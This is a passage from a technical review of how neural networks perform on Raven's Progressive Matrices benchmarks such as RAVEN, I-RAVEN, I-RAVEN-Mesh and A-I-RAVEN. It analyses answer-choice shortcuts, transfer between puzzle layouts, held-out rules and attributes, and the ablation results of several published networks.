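The same doubt applies to *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks* (Zhuo and Kankanhalli, 2020), which reports better-than-human accuracy. Its ResNet-50 received all 16 panels at once, including every candidate answer, and scored 70.6% when trained from scratch and 86.3% when first trained on photographs. Zhuo and Kankanhalli concluded that training on photographs improves generalisation. But the context-blind ResNet had reached 71.9% using the candidates alone, so the improvement may partly reflect better use of the shortcut.

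### The attribute bisection tree

Hu and colleagues kept RAVEN's grids and replaced the candidates, using a method they called an attribute bisection tree. They named the result Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN; Wu and colleagues call it Balanced-RAVEN. In its simplest form, the tree works like this on the worked puzzle:

1. Start with the right answer, a square of size 4 at grey level 5.
2. Choose an attribute and a new value for it, such as size 6. Copy the panel with that change, which gives two candidates.
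3. Choose a second attribute and a new value, such as grey level 8. Copy both candidates with that change, which gives four.
4. Choose a third attribute and a new value, such as a circle. Copy all four with that change, which gives eight.

The candidates are now all eight combinations of square or circle, size 4 or 6, and grey level 5 or 8. Each value appears four times, so a majority vote ties on every attribute.

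The table compares accuracy (%) on the two datasets, using figures Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected. The LEN network extends WReN by comparing panels in threes.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Context-blind ResNet | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| Context-blind CoPINet | 94.2 | 14.2 |
| WReN | 14.7 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| LEN | 72.9 | 41.4 |
| CoPINet | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| SCL | 91.6 | 95.0 |

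CoPINet and SCL scored almost the same on RAVEN but differed by 49 points on I-RAVEN. With 14,000 test puzzles, random guessing would nearly always score within about 0.6 points of 12.5%. The context-blind CoPINet scored 14.2%, which suggests that a slight regularity remains in the answer choices, but it is too weak to explain much of any network's score.

Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2021) proposed another correction, RAVEN-FAIR, in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*. In their tests, a context-blind ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN because of this difference.

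A network can also avoid the shortcut if it never trains on wrong candidates. *Abstract Reasoning via Logic-guided Generation* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to draw the missing panel, then chose the candidate closest to the drawing. The method reached 87.5% on I-RAVEN's Center layout but only 48.5% on Out-InCenter.

### What partial knowledge scores on I-RAVEN

A solver can score well above chance on I-RAVEN while ignoring some of the attributes. In the example above, each of the three attributes splits the eight candidates in half. A solver that works out the size and colour but ignores shape is left with two candidates and scores 50% by guessing between them. One that works out only the size is left with four and scores 25%.

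A solver that knows only some of the attributes scores lower on the original RAVEN than on I-RAVEN, unless it also uses the vote. With the RAVEN candidates in the earlier table, a solver that ignores size must guess among A, B, C and D, and scores 25% on average. One that knows only the size must guess among five candidates, and scores 20%. This may be why WReN and SCL, which score candidates separately, both did better on I-RAVEN. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even for networks that can't use the shortcut.

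Layouts with two components have more attributes that could vary. Left-Right has six: the shape, size and colour of each object. A tree that changes one attribute at each step produces eight candidates after three steps, so it can vary only three of these attributes. The other three have the same value in every candidate, so a solver can ignore them without losing accuracy.

Suppose that the generator picks the three attributes at random. A solver who ignores one of the six then has a half chance of needing it, and scores ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The same reasoning gives the other figures for Left-Right:

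| Attributes ignored | Center | Left-Right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 50% | 75% |
| Two | 25% | 55% |
| Three | 12.5% | 39% |

A solver could ignore everything on the left side of a Left-Right puzzle and still score about 39%, three times the chance level. A solver that ignores colour would score 50% on Center and 55% on Left-Right, where colour counts as two attributes.

Wu and colleagues report that CoPINet scored 54.4% on I-RAVEN's Center layout and 56.8% on Left-Right. A solver that ignored one attribute throughout would get scores close to these. A network with a partial grasp of every attribute could score the same, so we can't conclude that CoPINet ignored one. A score near 50% also doesn't necessarily mean that a network fully solves half the puzzles.

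### Training on one layout and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between layouts with their best network, a ResNet combined with a module called a Dynamic Residual Tree. The module received a description of each puzzle's layout and arranged its calculations accordingly, so the network didn't have to work out the structure of a new layout from the images.

The table compares networks trained on the test layout with networks trained on a different one (accuracy in percent).

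| Test layout | Trained on the same layout | Trained on another layout |
|---|---|---|
| Left-Right | 41.1 | 40.0 (Center), 39.5 (Up-Down) |
| Up-Down | 43.6 | 35.5 (Center), 38.1 (Left-Right) |
| 2x2Grid | 40.9 | 39.1 (3x3Grid) |
| 3x3Grid | 43.7 | 38.7 (2x2Grid) |

The network trained on Center scored 51.9% on Center, 40.0% on Left-Right and 35.5% on Up-Down. Zhang and colleagues took these drops as a sign of weak compositional reasoning, meaning a limited ability to apply rules learned on one object to two objects at once. But a network trained on Left-Right scored only 41.1% on that layout, so most of the drop on Left-Right probably reflects how hard the layout is for this network. Transfer to Up-Down was less complete, with a score eight points below that of a network trained on Up-Down.

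The small losses are not strong evidence of rule learning, because the networks had learned little to begin with. Each trained on about 6,000 puzzles, and the same design scored 65.8% on Left-Right after training on all the layouts.

Zhuo and Kankanhalli tested DCNet, which was much more accurate, on every pairing of the seven layouts. In this table, rows are training layouts and columns are test layouts. L-R, U-D, O-IC and O-IG stand for Left-Right, Up-Down, Out-InCenter and Out-InGrid.

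| Trained on | Center | 2x2Grid | 3x3Grid | L-R | U-D | O-IC | O-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.3 | 54.1 | 51.8 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 72.9 | 48.1 |
| 2x2Grid | 69.4 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 72.5 | 58.2 |
| 3x3Grid | 49.2 | 56.5 | 81.8 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 62.3 |
| L-R | 60.3 | 53.4 | 59.3 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 83.9 | 65.5 |
| U-D | 69.3 | 54.1 | 56.8 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 85.7 | 69.9 |
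| O-IC | 46.8 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 97.8 | 72.0 |
| O-IG | 48.3 | 44.6 | 51.8 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Average of the other six | 57.2 | 50.5 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 |

Transfer was best between Left-Right and Up-Down, at 91.7% in one direction and 93.3% in the other. Both layouts have two independent objects, and each is roughly the other turned on its side. Transfer was weakest from Out-InCenter to 2x2Grid, at 40.4%.

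Accuracy depended more on the test layout than on its similarity to the training layout. Networks trained on any other layout scored at least 75% on Left-Right and Up-Down, but none scored above 57% on 2x2Grid. Transfer between two layouts could also be much better in one direction than the other. A network trained on Center scored 84.8% on Left-Right, but one trained on Left-Right scored only 60.3% on Center.

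This last result would be odd if the networks had learned rules. A Center puzzle has one object to follow and a Left-Right puzzle has two, so a network that can handle Left-Right puzzles should find Center puzzles easier, as people do.

The flaw in RAVEN's answer choices could explain this. If the seven changes are spread evenly, each of Center's three attributes changes in about 2.3 wrong candidates, so its right value appears in about 5.7 of the eight candidates. Left-Right has six attributes, so each right value appears in about 6.8 of the eight. The majority value is clearer on Left-Right, so a network that relies on it should do better there. This could also explain why Zhang and colleagues' network did better on Left-Right than on Center when it trained on all the layouts.

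The majority vote works in every layout, so a network that has learned it could transfer to new layouts without having learned any rule. DCNet relies heavily on comparing candidates, so this is a serious possibility. It can't be the whole explanation, because Out-InGrid also has two components and transfer to it was poor. Object size may also matter, since a network trained on Left-Right has never processed a single large object in the centre of a panel.

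The layouts with grids are probably also harder to perceive. Wu and colleagues could read the objects' attributes from SCL's internal vectors with 99.4% accuracy on Center, but only 85.8% on 2x2Grid, 80.5% on Out-InGrid and 79.8% on 3x3Grid. SCL's accuracy on the I-RAVEN puzzles was also lower on 3x3Grid (89.5%) and Out-InGrid (87.7%) than on Center (99.0%).

When trained on 3x3Grid and tested on 2x2Grid, DCNet scored 20 points lower than a network trained on 2x2Grid. The loss in the other direction was 15 points. Zhang and colleagues expected 3x3Grid to be good preparation for 2x2Grid, because some of its panels contain similar arrangements of objects, but these results don't support that.

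Repeating all these pairings on I-RAVEN, which removes the majority-vote shortcut, would show how much of the transfer remains. The test would keep the 3×3 grid of panels, unlike I-RAVEN-X, a later extension with longer rows.

Odouard and Mitchell provide some evidence from networks that can't use the vote. They trained SCL and MRNet on five of RAVEN's layouts, leaving out Left-Right and Up-Down, and then made new puzzles by hand that expressed sameness and progression through different attributes and arrangements.

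| Network | RAVEN test puzzles | 210 sameness puzzles | 80 progression puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Both networks did much worse on the new puzzles, so removing the shortcut is not enough to make a network generalise well. In one example, MRNet recognised a progression in the number of sides when each panel held one shape, but not when each panel held several shapes in different positions.

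The cause of the drop is less clear, because the new puzzles changed more than the layout. Some of the sameness puzzles required the inner and outer objects in a panel to have the same shape, which is not one of RAVEN's rules. Odouard and Mitchell chose puzzles they thought people would find easy, but had not yet tested people on them.

### Adding a grid of lines to familiar puzzles

Małkiński and Mańdziuk built I-RAVEN-Mesh to test whether a network can build on what it has already learned. Each puzzle is an ordinary I-RAVEN puzzle with a pattern of lines, called a mesh, drawn over every panel. The mesh has 1 to 12 lines along the inner and outer edges of a 2×2 grid.

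One of RAVEN's four rules governs either the number of lines or their position. For example, the number may increase from two to four to six, or the third panel may contain every line that appears in either of the first two. Some familiar rules take a new form, such as progression of position, which rotates the pattern by 90 degrees from one panel to the next.

The original objects still follow their own rules. At least one wrong candidate differs from the right answer only in its mesh lines, so a solver that ignores the mesh must guess between at least two candidates and can't score above 50% on average.

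Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained one copy of each network only on I-RAVEN-Mesh, and another on all of I-RAVEN and then on I-RAVEN-Mesh. They repeated this with different amounts of I-RAVEN-Mesh data, from the full 42,000 training puzzles down to 1/64 of them, or about 656. The table gives the improvement from training on I-RAVEN first, in percentage points.

| Network | With 1/64 of the mesh puzzles | With all the mesh puzzles |
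|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 50.6 | 9.0 |
| SCL | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| STSN | 29.6 | 18.8 |
| PredRNet | 23.4 | 20.5 |

PredRNet is a network that learns by reducing the error in its own predictions. With 1/64 of the data, the improvement was below 15 points for five other networks:

- RelBase, which Spratley, Ehinger and Miller introduced in a 2020 study of generalisation in RAVEN
- MRNet
- CPCNet, which contrasts perceptual and conceptual features
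- SRAN, Hu and colleagues' own network
- CoPINet

These figures measure how much earlier training helps a network learn from further examples. They don't measure direct transfer, because every network trained on mesh puzzles before the test. Measuring direct transfer would require testing the networks on I-RAVEN-Mesh immediately after training on I-RAVEN.

Much of the improvement could come from practice on the parts of the puzzle that stay the same. A network trained on I-RAVEN has already practised recognising the shapes and applying the rules to them, so only the mesh is new, while a network that starts from scratch has to learn all three from only 656 puzzles.

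DRNet probably learned something about the mesh as well. A network trained from scratch is unlikely to score much below chance (12.5%), so an improvement of 50.6 points implies a final score of at least about 63%, which a solver that ignored the lines could not reach. The same argument doesn't work for SCL, because an improvement of 34.8 points from chance would bring it only to about 47%.

A small improvement is harder to interpret because it could mean that a network failed to reuse what it had learned, or that it learned well enough without the earlier training. RelBase scored highest (84.9%) of the 13 networks trained from scratch on the full I-RAVEN-Mesh set, so it may have had less to gain. CoPINet scored only 43.2% on I-RAVEN in the same study, so it had learned less that it could reuse.

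## Attributeless-I-RAVEN: familiar rules on attributes that followed only one rule in training

Małkiński and Mańdziuk built Attributeless-I-RAVEN (A-I-RAVEN) to run PGM's kind of test on I-RAVEN puzzles. Each regime has 42,000 training puzzles, compared with 1.2 million in PGM. Despite the benchmark's name, every attribute appears in training, but the held-out attribute follows only one rule there and different rules in the test.

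### One rule in training, three in the test

I-RAVEN has the same four rules as RAVEN, and *R* denotes this set. Each regime holds out one or two attributes and assigns each a training rule, *t*. The table shows which rules an attribute can follow.

| Attribute | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Held out | {*t*}: only the training rule | *R* − {*t*}: any of the other three |
| Not held out | *R*: any rule | *R*: any rule |

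Suppose that colour is held out and its training rule is constant. The worked puzzle from the first section, with progression of size and a constant grey level in each row, could then be a training puzzle. A test puzzle could look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | size 1, grey 1 | size 2, grey 2 | size 3, grey 3 |
| Row 2 | size 3, grey 5 | size 4, grey 6 | size 5, grey 7 |
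| Row 3 | size 2, grey 3 | size 3, grey 4 | ? |

The answer is a square of size 4 at grey level 5. In training, the grey level never changed along a row.

There are four primary regimes and six extended ones:

| Group | Held-out attribute | Rule in training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Position, colour, size or shape | Constant |
| Extended, pairs | Colour and size, colour and shape, or size and shape | Constant for both |
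| Extended, other rules | Colour | Progression, arithmetic or distribute three |

The position regime also covers number.

Unlike in PGM's shape-colour regime, a network that ignores colour here loses accuracy in training, because a candidate answer with the wrong grey level breaks the constant rule. But the network may learn only to check whether two greys match.

### Thirteen networks under the same settings

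Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 networks on every regime with the same optimiser and stopping rule, without data augmentation or tuning for individual networks. They also trained every network on rule labels and ran each one three times with different random seeds. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average over all ten regimes.

| Network | I-RAVEN | Position | Colour | Size | Shape | Colour and shape | Average |
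|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 83.4 | 76.7 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 49.5 | 32.0 | 56.3 |
| DRNet | 90.9 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 54.3 | 44.3 | 29.5 | 54.8 |
| RelBase | 89.6 | 76.6 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 29.7 | 54.1 |
| PredRNet | 88.8 | 73.7 | 59.4 | 47.5 | 40.2 | 28.0 | 47.5 |
| PrAE | 19.5 | 68.2 | 47.9 | 41.3 | 37.0 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
| CPCNet | 70.4 | 68.3 | 51.2 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 25.0 | 41.8 |
| SRAN | 58.2 | 56.9 | 38.3 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 34.4 |
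| STSN | 59.0 | 36.1 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| MRNet | 86.7 | 62.6 | 33.6 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| CoPINet | 43.2 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 26.9 |
| ALANS | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
| CNN-LSTM | 27.5 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| WReN | 18.4 | 17.3 | 16.9 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 15.6 |

PrAE and ALANS combine a neural network with explicit rules, and CNN-LSTM is a simple baseline.

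The best test score was 77.5% with position held out, 49.5% with shape held out, and 32.0% with both colour and shape held out. The networks had usually learned their training puzzles well. With shape held out, for example, SCL scored 95.9% in validation, 46 points above its test score.

Shape may be hardest because its values have no obvious visual order. Size runs from small to large and grey level from light to dark, so a network that can detect a progression in one has a similar pattern to detect in the other. To detect a progression in shape, the network has to treat a square as one step beyond a triangle.

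### What a solver would score by ignoring the held-out attribute

A score of 49.5% is far above the 12.5% chance level, but close to the 50% that a solver can score on I-RAVEN's Center layout while ignoring one attribute. A solver that ignores two can score 25%. The same calculation applies to A-I-RAVEN if it uses I-RAVEN's method for generating candidates. The table compares these figures with the results for Center puzzles alone (accuracy in percent).

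| Held out | Solver that ignores it | SCL | DRNet | RelBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| Size | 50 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| Shape | 50 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Colour and size | 25 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Colour and shape | 25 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 23.2 |
| Size and shape | 25 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

A solver that ignores colour can average at most 50% on these puzzles, so SCL, which scored 71.3%, must have made some use of colour under unfamiliar rules. It may not have identified the rule, though. When colour follows distribute three, the correct grey level already appears in both complete rows, so choosing an answer whose greys occur in the grid would often be enough to solve the puzzle.

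None of the 13 networks reached 50% accuracy on Center puzzles when shape was held out. When colour and shape were both held out, the best score was almost exactly what a solver would get using size alone. These results give no evidence that the networks could apply a familiar rule to shape.

Some networks did much worse than they would have by ignoring the attribute. MRNet scored 2.7% on Center puzzles in the shape regime, well below chance, so it had probably learned to reject candidates that changed the shape along a row.

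Across all seven layouts, a solver that ignores one of colour, size and shape would score roughly 57%, and one that ignores two of them roughly 31%. These estimates treat number and position as one attribute and assume that the generator picks at random which three attributes vary among the candidates. Under that assumption, the candidates in a fifth of Left-Right puzzles don't differ in the colour of either object, so those puzzles don't test colour, even in the colour regime.

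I-RAVEN-Mesh avoids this problem by always including a wrong candidate that differs only in the mesh. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe no such guarantee for A-I-RAVEN, and adding one would make the scores easier to interpret.

### Why the position scores are so high

In four of the seven layouts (Center, Left-Right, Up-Down and Out-InCenter), the objects can't move. Holding out position changes nothing in these layouts, so their test puzzles are in-distribution. Małkiński and Mańdziuk point this out when they discuss the results for each layout, but the overall score includes all seven layouts.

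The table separates the two groups, using averages of their figures for each layout. The last column gives accuracy on the three grid layouts in ordinary I-RAVEN, where no rule is held out.

| Network | Position regime, all layouts | Four fixed layouts | Three grid layouts | Grid layouts, ordinary I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 77.5 | 98.6 | 49.5 | 81.7 |
| SCL | 76.7 | 95.5 | 51.7 | 74.7 |
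| RelBase | 76.6 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| PrAE | 68.2 | 83.1 | 48.3 | 22.9 |
| MRNet | 62.6 | 95.9 | 18.2 | 72.5 |

On the puzzles that test position, the best networks scored about 50%, not 77%. MRNet's 62.6% comes almost entirely from the four fixed layouts. SCL also overtakes DRNet on the grid layouts.

A solver that ignored position but got everything else right would score 100% on the four fixed layouts and at least 50% on the other three, for an average of at least 78.6%. None of the 13 networks reached that average. The position regime therefore provides little evidence of generalisation, even though it looks the easiest in the main table.

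### Replacing constant with another training rule

When the training rule keeps colour constant along each row, a network never has to learn how colour changes. If this gap in training were the main problem, training with a rule that changes colour should help. Three of the extended regimes partly test this. The table gives test accuracy in percent for each training rule on colour.

| Network | Constant | Progression | Arithmetic | Distribute three |
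|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 70.0 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| RelBase | 67.4 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| SCL | 65.1 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| MRNet | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 18.6 |

Training on progression raised the scores of the three leading networks, but training on arithmetic or distribute three lowered them. Training with changing colours was therefore not enough. SCL's improvement with progression is uncertain because the standard deviation across its three runs was 10.1 points.

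The columns are hard to compare because the test changes with the training rule. The test for a network trained on progression includes constant colour, which is probably an easier rule to apply, but the test for a network trained on constant does not. Reporting accuracy for each combination of training rule and test rule would separate the effect of the training rule from that of the test rule.

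### How SCL shares what it learns between attributes

SCL had the highest average of the 13 networks with only 0.6 million parameters, compared with DRNet's 24.7 million. Wu and colleagues designed it to apply one rule detector to every attribute. It scores each candidate in four steps:

1. Place the candidate in the grid, and turn each of the nine panels into 80 numbers with a convolutional network.
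2. Split each panel's 80 numbers into ten groups, process every group with the same small network, and join the results into 80 new numbers. After training, some of these numbers track a single attribute, such as size.
3. Take the first number from all nine panels, and pass these nine values to a small relationship network, which produces five outputs. Repeat with the same network for each of the other 79 numbers.
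4. Pass all 400 outputs to a final network, which produces the candidate's score.

The relationship network in step 3 applies the same weights to every number, whether it tracks size or colour. If it learns to detect a steady increase in size, it can in principle detect one in colour. When Wu and colleagues gave each group its own weights instead, accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 95.0% to 12.3%, which is chance level.

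SCL did much better on withheld rule–attribute pairs than on A-I-RAVEN. Each experiment withheld one pair from training, such as progression of colour, and tested on puzzles that all contained it. Over nine pairs, SCL averaged 90.0%, about two points below its validation accuracy. CoPINet averaged 34.7%, nearly 15 points below its validation accuracy.

The main difference is that colour still followed the other rules in training in that experiment, whereas in A-I-RAVEN it follows only one. Training settings also differed, since Wu and colleagues tuned theirs for SCL, trained for 300 passes through the data and kept the best of five runs. But weaker training can't explain SCL's result on shape in A-I-RAVEN, because its validation accuracy there was 95.9%.

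A possible reason is that SCL's final network doesn't share its weights across the 400 outputs, so it must learn separately how each one affects the score. If colour is always constant in training, the final network may learn that anything except "constant" in the colour outputs indicates a wrong candidate. The relationship network could then detect a progression of colour correctly, and the final network would still count it against the right answer. When only one pair is missing from training, the training data still includes right answers in which colour changes along the row.

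Retraining only the final network on a few test-style puzzles would show whether the relationship network already detects the new rule. A quick rise in accuracy would mean that it probably does.

### PoNG and its ablations

Małkiński and Mańdziuk later tested PoNG, which has 3.1 million parameters, on the same regimes. It encodes each panel separately and then passes all nine through three reasoning blocks. Each block sums the outputs of four parallel pathways. Two are ordinary convolutions over all the panels. The other two apply shared weights to each row and to each pair of rows, followed by context normalisation, which rescales values relative to others in the same group.

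The table compares PoNG's accuracy (in percent) with that of the best of the 13 earlier networks and with the rough estimates for a solver that ignores the held-out attributes.

| Held out | Solver that ignores it | Best of the 13 | PoNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | about 57 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| Size | about 57 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Shape | about 57 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| Colour and size | about 31 | 40.8 | 44.7 |
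| Colour and shape | about 31 | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Size and shape | about 31 | 33.5 | 32.1 |

PoNG scored well above the estimates for colour and size, but only slightly above the estimate for shape. When shape and another attribute were held out, it did little better than a solver that ignored both. It scored 79.3% on position, less than a point above the minimum for a solver that ignores position.

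Changing the training rule for colour affected PoNG differently from the earlier networks. PoNG scored 81.4% when colour followed progression in training, 81.3% when it followed distribute three and 70.0% when it followed arithmetic, so distribute three is a poor training rule only for some networks.

To find out which parts mattered, Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed them and retrained the network on the primary regimes:

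| Version | I-RAVEN | Position | Colour | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PoNG | 95.9 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 59.4 |
| No ordinary pathways | 92.8 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 49.5 |
| No row pathways | 95.6 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 53.9 |
| No context normalisation | 96.0 | 80.3 | 75.4 | 66.6 | 57.5 |
| No rule labels | 79.7 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| No row pathways, normalisation or labels | 81.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 46.0 |

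Removing the ordinary pathways reduced accuracy most on size, by 15 points. It reduced accuracy on I-RAVEN itself by only three points, so in-distribution testing would have greatly understated the pathways' importance.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk conclude that context normalisation helps the network apply rules to new attributes, since accuracy on colour and size fell without it. They also show examples in which the version without it chose a candidate that was wrong only in the held-out attribute. But normalisation operates inside the row pathways, and removing those pathways entirely barely changed the scores on colour and size. Normalisation may mainly prevent the row pathways from lowering accuracy on these attributes. Removing the pathways lowered the score on shape by 5.5 points, so they may help there, although the full network's scores on shape had a larger standard deviation of 6.9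 points.

Rule labels improved every score, but they can't be the only reason for PoNG's lead. Even the most reduced version, which trained without labels, scored 76.2% on colour and 66.9% on size. The best of the 13 earlier networks scored 70.0% and 65.6% with labels. The ablations don't show what causes this remaining advantage.

The comparison with the earlier networks is also not quite even. Those networks used a weight of 1 on the label loss, while PoNG uses weights of 25 and 5 on its two label losses. Some of the earlier networks might improve with a higher weight.

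### Ranking networks that failed to train

PrAE scored 19.5% on ordinary I-RAVEN but 68.2% on the position regime, which is supposed to be harder. Validation accuracy, which was 19.4% on I-RAVEN and 80.1% on position, explains most of this difference. PrAE had learned the restricted puzzles but had barely learned the ordinary ones, so its higher position score doesn't mean that it generalises unusually well.

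Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, reported 77.0% for PrAE on I-RAVEN, but they trained it only on the 2x2Grid layout and tested it on all seven. They trained it in three stages, first to detect whether a region contains an object, then to recognise the object's attributes, and finally on everything together. They found that PrAE had difficulty learning from the answers alone, and that its calculations were too demanding to train it on 3x3Grid.

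The common set-up used all seven layouts and did not tune networks individually, which probably put PrAE at a disadvantage. Holding an attribute constant may have made the training puzzles simple enough for it to learn. This would explain why its validation accuracy also rose to about 60% when colour, size or shape was held out.

PrAE could also fail on some runs but not others. When colour followed arithmetic in training, its mean test accuracy was 43.0%, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points. Two runs at about 58% and one at chance would produce these figures.

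STSN was unstable on most regimes. To find the objects in a panel, it starts from random vectors and refines them until each represents a different part of the image. *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects* (Mondal, Webb and Cohen, 2023) trained it to choose the answer and reconstruct the panels, with data augmentation and without rule labels. Its published accuracy on I-RAVEN is 95.7%. Under the common settings, Małkiński and Mańdziuk obtained 59.0% with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, and their later PoNG paper reports 51.0% with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. With size and shape held out, STSN stayed at chance even in validation. The cause of this instability is unclear, but a mean over three such runs is weak evidence of how well the design can generalise.

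A fairer ranking would compare only networks that had learned the training puzzles about equally well. In the shape regime, five networks scored between 93% and 96% in validation:

| Network | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SCL | 95.9 | 49.5 |
| DRNet | 93.9 | 44.3 |
| RelBase | 93.4 | 44.1 |
| PredRNet | 93.9 | 40.2 |
| MRNet | 93.0 | 19.4 |

These networks' test scores differ by 30 points, so they had learned very different things from the same training puzzles. SCL leads DRNet by about five points, which is more than the variation between runs (below two points for both). Its lead in the average over all ten regimes is only 1.5 points, and that average includes the inflated position scores.

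## Rules withheld from training, with human solvers for comparison

In A-I-RAVEN, every rule appears in training on at least some attributes. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* uses a more severe test that removes a rule from training altogether. A team at Harvard ran a milder test that removes only a few rule–attribute pairs, and also gave its puzzles to people.

### Removing whole rules from I-RAVEN

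In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Binze Li deleted every I-RAVEN training puzzle in which any attribute follows the progression rule. For a second training set, Li also deleted every puzzle with the arithmetic rule, which left only the constant and distribute-three rules. The table gives accuracy in percent on new puzzles, averaged over the seven layouts.

| Model | Progression omitted: trained rules | Progression omitted: omitted rule | Both omitted: trained rules | Both omitted: omitted rules |
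|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| CoPINet | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| DCNet | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |

The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received text instead of images. Each object was described by eight numbers, four for its place in the panel and one each for shape, size, grey level and angle. From these descriptions, the network generated one for the missing panel. Errors in recognising images therefore can't explain why its accuracy fell by 46 points when one rule was withheld from training and by 62 when two were.

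CoPINet and DCNet had to work from the images, so their lower scores don't show that they reason worse. They had also learned the training rules poorly, which makes their failures on omitted rules harder to interpret. Both did better on the trained rules when Li removed two rules instead of one, probably because the remaining puzzles were simpler.

### Why token accuracy hid wrong answers

Li also measured the share of tokens (small units of text, such as one number) that the transformer got right. On Center puzzles with progression omitted, the reported token accuracy was 96.9%, but the transformer chose the right candidate only 45.3% of the time.

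One wrong number can lead the network to the wrong answer. In the worked puzzle, the right answer is a square of size 4 at grey level 5. If the network outputs size 3 and gets everything else right, seven of its eight numbers are correct, but the description matches a wrong candidate. Some of the numbers also require no reasoning. In Center, the four that give the object's position never change.

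The 96.9% is probably a misprint for 86.9%. Li also reports a token error rate, and in every other layout the accuracy and the error rate add up to about 100%. For Center the error rate is 13.1%. With the corrected figure, the gap between token accuracy and correct answers is still more than 40 points.

### Does the drop show memorisation?

Li concludes that current models rely more on memorising patterns than on abstract reasoning. The transformer can't have memorised whole puzzles, because it solved 100% of the new puzzles with trained rules in four of the seven layouts. It could have memorised which sequences of values are acceptable under each rule. But it could also have learned general forms of constant, arithmetic and distribute three and still been unable to solve progression, the omitted rule. Either would produce a high score on the trained rules and a low one on progression, so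 the drop doesn't favour either explanation. Testing the trained rules on new values would better distinguish them.

It is also unclear how well the transformer handled the omitted rules. Li describes the test puzzles as containing only the omitted rule, which could mean that every attribute follows it or that at least one attribute in each puzzle does. If the second is correct, a solver can score well by ignoring the affected attributes and using the others.

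We can estimate that score for Center, which has three attributes. If each attribute is equally likely to follow any of the four rules, 37 of the 64 possible combinations include progression. Progression applies to one attribute in 27 of them, and a solver that ignores that attribute scores 50%. It applies to two attributes in nine combinations (25%) and to all three in one (12.5%). The average over the 37 combinations is about 43%. The table gives this estimate, and similar ones for the other conditions, beside the transformer's accuracy.

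| Omitted from training | Layout | Solver that ignores the affected attributes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Center | about 43 | 45.3 |
| Progression | Left-Right | about 60 | 49.3 |
| Progression and arithmetic | Center | about 34 | 33.9 |
| Progression and arithmetic | Left-Right | about 41 | 32.8 |

On this reading, the transformer did no better than a solver with no grasp of the omitted rules. But if every attribute in the test puzzles follows an omitted rule, a solver that ignored those rules would score 12.5%, and the transformer's 45.3% would show considerable transfer. The right conclusion therefore depends on how Li selected the test puzzles. Li also does not report how much the results vary between training runs.

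*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) provides evidence against the broader claim that transformers only match new cases to similar old ones. It tests transformers on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row of 0s and 1s changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Each rule has eight cases, and the researchers hid one during training. In the automaton called Rule 30, the pattern 110 produces 0, but two of the three most similar patterns produce 1, so a network that relied on similarity would get this case wrong. The transformer still passed the researchers' threshold of 70% accuracy on it in all ten runs.

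The result is limited because the transformer did not reliably recover any hidden case under Rule 150, which applies XOR to all three cells. It had also trained on the other seven cases of the same rule, whereas Li's transformer had no examples of progression.

### Withholding pairs in SimplifiedRPM

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, withheld rule–attribute pairs from training in a smaller puzzle called SimplifiedRPM. The solver sees a sample row of three panels and must decide which of two other rows follows the same rule–attribute pair. In one example, the objects in the sample row all have the same shape but vary in number and position. The correct row also keeps shape constant, while the wrong one keeps number constant.

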